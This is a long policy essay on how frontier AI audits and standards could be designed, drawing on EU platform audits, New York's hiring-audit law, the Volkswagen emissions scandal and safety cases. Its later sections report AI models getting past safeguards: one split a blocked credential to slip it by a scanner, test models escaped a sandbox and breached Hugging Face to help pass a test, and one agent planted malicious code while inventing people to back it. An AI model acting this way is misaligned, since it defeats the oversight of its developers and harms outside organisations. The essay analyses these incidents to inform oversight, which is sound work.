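The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out detailed rules. Auditors are entitled to see data and testing environments, enter premises and question staff, and platforms may not influence their methods. Auditors must reach "reasonable" assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. Every report follows one template and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty. The Commission wanted the reports to give the public a basis for comparison.

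The duties are often vague. For example, platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" way and suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Under the regulation, auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform already uses. If the platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Brackwell would get this conclusion, with a comment that 50% seems low.

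Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first audit reports and found them unambitious. EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, copied the wording of the law as its criteria and added "management's definition" of difficult terms where it could. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, said that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. EY therefore took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours, Facebook's own figure, and "frequently" to mean at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block for the user. Facebook had not defined "without undue delay" for notices from trusted flaggers, organisations officially recognised for spotting illegal content.

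These reports are hard to compare, even though EY audited five of the eight social networks in the first round. Each platform could supply its own benchmarks, and auditors left different provisions without a conclusion. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, on the grounds that the Commission was investigating and might find contrary evidence. These provisions included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are the part of the law most like an AI safety framework.

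FTI Consulting, which audited X, assessed those duties despite a similar investigation. It reported seeing no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. It also ran readability tests on X's terms of service and named the benchmark it used. FTI found a substantial number of problems. Holznagel prefers this audit but accepts that X may have complied less than its rivals. A reader of the reports can't tell how much of the difference comes from the platform and how much from the auditor.

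Holznagel mostly blames the auditors. He thinks the law is the criterion, so auditors have to interpret it, and that some disagreement between them is healthy. But the regulation requires auditors to start from the platform's benchmarks and to treat doubts about them as comments, so its drafters share the blame. More independent interpretation would probably expose more weak benchmarks. But reports would not be comparable if EY read "timely" as three days and FTI read it as one, so the Commission or a court has to choose a number to make them comparable.

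The draft rules drew more than 40 public comments, and Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, says that every group of commenters wanted clearer criteria. The audit firm Forvis Mazars expected platforms and auditors to have a common understanding of the criteria by the second round of audits, in 2025. The think tank interface asked for standard descriptions of risks so that readers could compare audits, but criticized numerical scores for how likely or severe a risk is. The first audit reports suggest that the criteria were still unclear, although Holistic AI thought the final rules largely met the commenters' concerns.

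The audits did reveal the platforms' private benchmarks. Regulators now know about the 72-hour benchmark and can decide whether it is too long. Early audits of AI companies against their own plans could be similarly useful if officials collect the companies' promises and use them to write a common minimum standard. The European experience also suggests that standardizing access, assurance and the report template does little to make audits comparable while companies supply the criteria.

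### The standards available for AI

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, deals mainly with access and independence. According to Adan and colleagues, it calls for evaluators to have at least open-ended query access to a model and ideally access to its internals. They should also have enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. A checklist lets evaluators show readers which conditions they met.

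Some of its independence rules are loose. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left Larkfield last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the recorded answer was no even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures of the talks, but the checklist alone would not have revealed them. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before a paper's submission.

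AEF-1 also bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it has no such rule for the developer's rivals. OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in the company the year before. If Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

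The AI Evaluator Forum could close these gaps by rewording a few clauses. A bigger limitation for anyone who wants to use AEF-1 in law is that it has no safety criteria. An evaluator could meet every condition while testing Brackwell's filter, report 52%, and have no basis in AEF-1 for calling that a failure. The Forum says far more work is needed and wants conditions like these codified and enforced.

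ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, offer something closer to a conventional certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. Companies can use the certificates internationally, and the criteria for management are common to all of them, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Brackwell could decide that 50% is enough, document its reasons, review the decision every year and probably keep its certificate.

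Another ISO/IEC specification, on evaluating the quality of AI systems, omits exact metrics and thresholds because they vary between systems, according to the AI Standards Hub. Accountants have ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial audits. The AI audit firm BABL AI argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that ISAE 3000 already provides the structure, including separate roles for whoever is responsible for a system, whoever measures it and whoever commissions the audit. On this view, only the right content for AI is missing. That content is the hard part, but the structure may help auditors in Illinois work out what "generally accepted auditing standards" means.

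The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been similarly cautious. NIST's *Outline* for a standard on AI testing puts specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and some are immature. Yet a 2026 report that NIST published lists testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need standards. NIST has also launched a programme of standardised evaluations on data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Such tests could produce comparable figures for Larkfield and Brackwell, though somebody would still have to decide which figures were acceptable.

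In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The code of practice covers general-purpose models like Osier, for which these standards are not designed. The EU was still working out who is qualified to evaluate such models when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July. The Commission has since presented a report on the *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Even precise rules on who may test Osier would not define what result is good enough.

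In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious arrangement, a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American securities brokers under government oversight. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would create benchmarks for abilities in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

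Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it in mid-September, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei would prefer a federal agency that can block releases from the day it starts work.

Shared benchmarks would fill a gap, since none of the other standards specifies how to measure a dangerous ability so that developers can be compared. But benchmarks of a model's abilities would not reveal Larkfield's late signature or poorly guarded weights. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a duty to fix what testers find and a clear division of responsibilities. Choosing a passing score is also delicate if the industry funds the body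 that chooses it, because Brackwell would then be helping to fund the people who decide whether 52% is enough.

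## How a fixed standard can fail

Suppose a government settles the argument about Larkfield and Brackwell with a law requiring every developer's filter to stop at least 90% of the dangerous biology requests in a shared pool. Neither company could then lower its own standard. But the rule could still fail in four ways. The test might cover too little of the danger. Developers might learn to pass it without making their models safer. Models might improve until they all score about the same. Or the result might be for a model that its developer has already replaced.

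### Measuring too little

New York City's Local Law 144 requires the best-studied fixed audit in AI. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor before they may use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

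*Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer only has to publish the 0.75 and may keep using the tool.

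The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks suitable people, because even a lottery would score close to 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits that used applicant scores from a random-number function, which the law permits as "test data" when real data are scarce. The law also doesn't require figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

Auditors may combine data from different jobs and employers, and this pooling can hide discrimination that the formula would otherwise catch. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs. The disfavoured sex has a ratio of 0.6 in each job. In the pooled data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1.

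For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if equal numbers of men and women apply and the employer interviews only the top 20, 16 of whom are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on invented profiles, adds two measures that an impact ratio can't replace: how often a decision changes when only the name changes, and whether a group gets lower scores even when the decisions are equal.

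Many applicants also don't state their sex or race. In the first example, suppose there were 20 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's ratio would fall to 0.63. If it selected them all, women would become the most selected group, with a ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratios for the published audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of them could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. On the milder assumption that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure was 28%.

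An AI safety standard could be narrow in the same way. The 90% rule would cover neither Osier's hacking abilities nor how Larkfield guards its weights, yet a hospital might take a pass as approval of the whole company. One vendor in New York wrote that its bias audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias.

### Who complied, and who checked

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as if looking for work. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered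 a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had nothing to report.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in these reports were below 0.8, but audit firms told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for withholding it is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

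Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's result, because a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%, and each distinct report in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios on average.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum of its own, so a bad audit result has consequences only through other laws, which can change. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. That December, New York State added claims of this kind to its human rights law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

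The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible.

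Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a way to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Its attitude may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner, plans for 71 more staff and a new team of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Connecticut's legislators drew on the New York law in writing their own, which takes effect in October 2027, but they chose notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

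New York's ratio measured too little and its enforcement was weak, and fixing one problem would not have fixed the other. Because New York had both problems at once, its experience can't show how well a narrow audit works when somebody enforces it.

### Passing the test and polluting on the road

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in about 482,000 American diesel cars to cheat the official emissions test. In that test a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from clues such as how little the steering wheel moved, and then ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it ran them at reduced strength, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

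Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, because the cars passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a laboratory run by California's regulator. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the nonprofit that commissioned the work, had expected the cars sold in the United States to do well. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year after the results came out, and admitted the truth only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

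The manufacturer could cheat because it knew exactly how officials would measure nitrogen oxides. The limit itself was not the problem, since the researchers used the same one. If Larkfield knew the 2,000 requests in the official pool, it could likewise train its filter to stop 99% of them while still stopping only 81% of new ones. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria to be protected against gaming.

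Most gaming is less blatant than Volkswagen's. European carmakers found many legal ways to score well on the old laboratory test of fuel use, and the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. AI developers are more likely to slip into this kind of gaming than to write cheating software. Training a filter on requests that resemble the test is an ordinary way to improve the filter, and Larkfield's staff could do it without intending to deceive anyone. A model may even behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, without anyone having programmed it to.

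Unpredictable tests are harder to apply consistently. When European regulators added road tests in 2017, they at first let new car models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because traffic, weather and portable equipment make the readings less exact. Auditors who write new requests for each visit will sometimes write harder ones, and a company that narrowly fails can fairly complain.

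### When the best models reach full marks

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the nonprofit ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

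These games don't measure danger, but if scores on a test of some dangerous ability had risen the same way, a rule written in March requiring an audit of any model that scored above 50% would at first have covered no models. Eight months later it would have covered the leading ones, and it would probably soon cover many ordinary models too. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audit duties, so the range of models a threshold covers could change completely before anyone applied it.

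A test also gives little information at either end of its scale. When every model scores near zero, nobody can tell which is closest to succeeding, and an official who took the March 2026 scores as a safety margin would have been badly wrong. When several models score 100%, the test can't show whether one is far more capable than the others. The best model's score on ARC-AGI-3 went from the bottom of the scale to the top in at most eight months. Regulators could replace a test that models have outgrown, but they would then need a new pass mark, with no history of scores to help them choose it.

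With a pass mark of 80%, a rule would also have to specify the test setup, because the same model's two November scores fall on either side of that mark. The standard setup allows a fairer comparison between developers, but the adapted setup is more informative about a dangerous ability because criminals can adapt their tools too.

A pass mark for safeguards has the opposite problem, because the score can stay the same while the danger grows. Suppose Larkfield's filter always stops 90 of every 100 dangerous requests. If Osier's help gives an amateur a 1% chance of success, the ten requests that get through lead to 0.1 expected successes. If a later version of Osier raises that chance to 20%, the same ten requests lead to two expected successes, so the expected harm is 20 times greater even though the filter still passes.

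### An annual audit and a new model every fortnight

On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every two weeks. If Larkfield released models at that rate and auditors took ten weeks to examine one, Larkfield would release five more before they finished. Illinois gives a company another 30 days to publish the report, enough time for about two more models. If one audit started each year, the latest public report would describe a model between 14 and 66 weeks old.

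Annual audits suit company accounts because later events can't change what a company earned in a past year. But people will read an AI audit mainly as a guide to the product they can use now, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

The mismatch is less serious than it looks from the arithmetic, because seven busy weeks aren't representative of a whole year. Some releases are also cheaper or smaller versions of a model that auditors already know. Findings about the organisation stay valid for longer than findings about a model. For example, if nobody at Larkfield waits for the head of safety in March, they probably won't in June either. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine governance and safety culture at intervals, review major changes when they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically.

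A yearly audit deadline doesn't guarantee new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 under Local Law 144, but found 2024 follow-ups for only 13. Some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Few readers would have noticed, because employers often posted the new report at the old web address. Without version numbers, even the researchers struggled to tell whether a tool had changed.

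### Why fixed rules have defenders

It is hard to dispute whether a company has met a numerical standard. Larkfield's lawyers could spend months disputing whether a filter is "appropriate", but they could hardly dispute that 81% falls short of a required 90%. Facebook's auditors could accept the company's own definition of "timely" only because European law had not defined the word.

Fixed rules are also easier to enforce, partly because outsiders can help. Under New York's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, since no group can have a higher selection rate than the most selected group. But Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors had interpreted the comparison group differently. Six researchers with no legal powers could spot the error from published documents. If the law had required only a fair assessment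 of bias, it would have been much harder to show that any auditor was wrong. Someone with authority still has to act on such errors, and the city mostly didn't.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained when this saving is worth having in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Precise rules take more work to write than vague standards because officials must settle the details in advance, but they take less work to apply because nobody has to settle those details in every case. Precision is therefore more worthwhile when a rule applies often. That counts against detailed rules for frontier AI if they govern only one audit a year at each of eight developers. The case for them is stronger if they also apply to every release, since 20 releases a year at each developer would add 160 uses of the same rule.

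The last argument for a common number is fairness. Brackwell can't do better than Larkfield by promising less, and having more lawyers helps a company less. But a developer whose model knows almost no virology would have to build the same filter as Larkfield, at the same expense and for very little benefit.

### What judgement would repair, and what it would make worse

Flexible judgement would help most where a standard measures too little, provided the auditor is the one exercising it. An auditor free to look beyond the impact ratio could examine engineering and nursing jobs separately and check how older applicants fared. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the New York rules leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, so auditors already have some of this freedom. However, an employer who doesn't want to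 know about problems can choose an auditor who is less likely to look for them.

A standard can also fail when it leaves judgement to the audited company. Local Law 144 fixed the formula but let employers decide whether the law applied to them. This discretion did more than the formula to keep the public uninformed. Two changes that Wright and colleagues put forward would make the law more rigid. They recommend defining the covered tools by their purpose, regardless of how employers say they use them, and suggest that a better law could also set a minimum ratio.

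Auditors' judgement could both reduce gaming and increase it. Larkfield can't train its filter on requests that an auditor will invent next month, so letting auditors choose the tests makes gaming harder. But if they can also decide what counts as passing, a company can look for a lenient auditor. One auditor in New York announced whether tools had "passed", though the law defines no pass, and did so even when data on most applicants' sex or race was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Auditors can also choose favourable data, which researchers have called discrimination-hacking.

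When a test becomes too easy for models, an auditor with discretion can switch to a harder one the same week, without waiting for a legislature. But if Larkfield's auditor switches in May and Brackwell's in September, nobody can compare the two companies over the summer, and neither company can show whether it has improved on the year before.

Giving auditors discretion would probably make audits more out of date, because careful judgement takes time. Auditors have to read decision logs, interview staff and hear the company's objections. An annual audit is late however good the auditor's judgement is. A computer could send the 2,000 standard requests to every new version of Osier overnight. Because a new version comes out every fortnight, this crude test may be the only outside check that some versions get.

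## Ways to keep a binding standard adaptable

A regulator could order Larkfield to send 2,000 official requests to its filter before every release. That would be a rule, because it prescribes a specific act. The regulator could instead order Larkfield to show that Osier is acceptably unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. That would be a principle, and Larkfield would have to work out how to comply. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with driving, where a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle.

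Officials have to know what good behaviour looks like before they can write a rule. With a principle, they can judge a company's behaviour after it has acted, so a principle goes out of date more slowly and leaves companies free to invent better safeguards. But it can also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure, because a company whose view of acceptable risk turns out to be wrong can point out that the regulator accepted it.

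Many requirements fall in between. An order to stop 90% of dangerous requests sets the result but lets Larkfield choose how to build the filter. Schuett and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the level of detail separately for each requirement. They think lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report, for example, but should leave the methods for preventing misuse open because those methods change quickly.

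Overall, they advise starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and writing more rules as good practice becomes clear. The plan depends on that supervision, and they suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. It also rests on seven stated assumptions. One is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is plausible for a company with Larkfield's $4 billion in revenue but less so for a start-up. Another is that officials can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules for them. If that is wrong, the case for starting with principles is much weaker.

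Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number, but warn that early design choices tend to last. A government that begins with loose principles may struggle to tighten them unless its first law explains how. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* presents California's SB 53 as a partial answer because it requires developers to disclose evidence that lawmakers can later use to write better rules.

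David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, thinks the debate has to go beyond specific rules or new laws and address culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes Robinson's essay and goes further, arguing that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture because people determined to game them will always succeed. Even if that is true, a regulator can only fine a company for its conduct, such as skipping a test, and not for having the wrong attitude.

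### Goals in the statute, details beneath it

Lawmakers often combine principles and rules in layers. The legislature sets a goal, an agency adds regulations, and a standards body writes technical details that it can change without a new law. For Larkfield, the statute might require developers to keep biological risk acceptably low, and a technical standard would set the 90% pass mark. If a new version of Osier made each amateur who got past the filter 20 times more likely to succeed, the standards body could keep the expected harm the same by raising the pass mark to 99.5%.

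In the European Union, a company that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means officials presume it has complied with the law. This gives companies certainty, but a gap in the standard is in effect a gap in the law until the standards body closes it.

Layering also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the details. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If a statute gave legal force to whatever this body published, the companies under audit could write the terms of their own audits.

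### Room for auditors to look further

A standard can specify the audit process and let auditors choose the methods, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Larkfield's auditors might watch amateurs attempt a harmless laboratory task with Osier's help, while Brackwell's auditors spend the same amount of time attacking its filter. Both choices could be sensible, but nobody could use the results to rank the two companies. A lazy auditor could also complete every required step with easy tests.

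Another design splits each audit into a common core and an open-ended part. A standards body sets the core tests, which every auditor runs. Auditors then spend a fixed share of the time, perhaps a quarter, looking wherever they choose for risks that the standard doesn't list. When they find a new risk, the standards body can add a test for it to the core.

OpenAI has done something similar internally. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods and that staff used under monitoring. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. For example, when a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, it split the credential in two and reassembled it later. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions. OpenAI then replayed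 some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. By the company's own assessment, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor.

An open-ended search that finds nothing proves little. It is also hard to show that an auditor searched badly, though the standard could at least require the auditor to list what they tried and for how long. Larkfield could fairly object to being fined for a danger that no document had mentioned. A finding outside the core should therefore require the company to respond by a deadline, and lead to a penalty only if it doesn't.

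### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear companies already write them. A very short one for Osier might look like this.

| Part | Larkfield's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing Osier behind its filter will not noticeably raise the chance that an amateur makes a biological weapon |
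| Argument | An amateur would need about ten dangerous answers. The filter stops most dangerous requests, and nobody outside Larkfield can run Osier without the filter |
| Evidence | The filter stopped 93% of 2,000 official requests, and a security audit found that the stored weights were well protected |

A reviewer has to test the argument as well as the evidence. If each dangerous request had a separate 7% chance of getting through, the chance of ten in a row succeeding would be about three in a trillion. But a trick that gets one request past the filter will probably work on the next nine, so someone who knows one might get all ten answers. The 93% block rate is correct in both cases, so to support its claim Larkfield would also need evidence on how hard the tricks are to find and how quickly it bans people who use them. An auditor who only compared 93% with a 90% pass mark would have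 no reason to ask about either.

Safety cases adapt well because each new model needs a new argument. The developer writes the case, and the regulator or auditor decides whether to accept it. One danger is that a company writes a persuasive case and the reviewer misses what it left out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the methods are immature, that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that more dangerous future systems are safe, and that regulators and developers still need to build the capacity to review the cases.

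OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but not the model's later use. They included tamper-proof records of AI agents' actions and live monitoring that can pause a training run.

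According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. OpenAI therefore both writes the safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. In a compulsory system, someone outside the company would need the power to reject them.

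Outside reviewers might not agree with each other, however. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about. It was 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

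This is limited evidence about safety cases. Choosing the more promising research idea is more a matter of taste than deciding whether evidence supports a claim, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. But the evidence should still worry anyone who expects officials to judge safety practices easily. As a simple precaution, two reviewers could judge Larkfield's case separately, discuss their verdicts, and publish any remaining disagreement. Replacing the reviewers with AI would not yet help, since the best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

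### Conclusions that lapse and standards that change

An audit's conclusions can also be set to expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should have conditions and lapse automatically when any condition stops being true. For example, the finding that Osier's filter works might lapse after six months, or as soon as Larkfield alters the filter or gives Osier new tools. The auditor writes the conditions. Automated monitoring could detect some of the changes, but Larkfield would have to report the others.

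It is hard to decide which changes should invalidate an audit. If every new model invalidated the whole audit, a company that released one every two weeks would never hold a valid audit, because each audit takes ten weeks. If only "significant" changes did, Larkfield would in practice decide for itself what was significant, much as employers in New York decided whether the hiring law covered their software. It would be better for each finding to lapse only when a change affects it. Giving Osier new tools should invalidate the finding about what Osier can do, but not the finding about whether Larkfield's staff wait for the head of safety.

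A regulator or standards body can revise a binding standard on a schedule or after an incident, as developers already do with their own safety plans. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists update procedures among the features these plans share, and OpenAI formally reviews one of its frameworks at least every 12 months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

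If a standard is revised only after an incident, the change comes too late for the first victims and depends on somebody reporting what happened. OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that it had reported misbehaving models irregularly, often waiting until it had several reports to publish together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now ask for an incident to be made public, but the company's technical staff decide whether to publish it.

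### Competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, one of the scholars who advised California in November, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more radical arrangement called regulatory markets. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would write their own detailed requirements and compete to achieve the outcomes at lower cost, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. California's law on independent verification organisations uses part of this idea, since applicants propose their own methods, but developers don't have to hire a verification organisation.

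Competition among licensed private regulators could produce better tests faster than any committee. But for this to work, the government has to be able to measure outcomes. With self-driving cars it can count crashes, but it has no similar count for catastrophes that have never happened. A lenient regulator could attract clients for years before anyone saw the consequences. And if Larkfield and Brackwell chose different regulators, nobody could compare their results.

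New Zealand tried something similar in the early 1990s, when it replaced detailed building rules with broad performance requirements and let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve buildings. Thousands of new houses leaked and rotted, often years after approval. Untreated timber and fashionable designs contributed, but Peter May, in a 2003 study that Schuett and colleagues cite, treats the case largely as a failure of accountability.

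### The attacks of July 2026

Suppose a government had adopted an audit standard in January 2026 that covered biological weapons, the theft of model weights, and criminals who use AI for hacking, but nobody had thought to include the risk of a model attacking outsiders on its own initiative while its developer was testing it.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Metz explains in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that they were looking for secret information that would help them pass the test.

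The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). By then, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

There had been warnings since at least May, when agents in OpenAI's test environment used an internal software store to pass messages. In early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. The long-running model that OpenAI had paused had also spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to post its work on a public website. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic researcher had urged an early version of Mythos to escape from a sandbox. The model did so, then took further steps that the company found more concerning.

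The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI had deliberately given the agents it was testing internet access, so they did not have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

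According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. The omission in the imagined standard would therefore have mattered at several developers.

### Which designs would have caught it

| Design | Would it have exposed the risk? | Earliest likely date | Cost in comparability |
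|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the statute, technical standards beneath | Only once the standards body had amended the standard | After July | Low |
| Fixed process, free choice of method | If the auditors chose to test the sandbox | Spring | High |
| Common core and open-ended search | Probably, if auditors were inside at the right time | May | None for the core, high for the rest |
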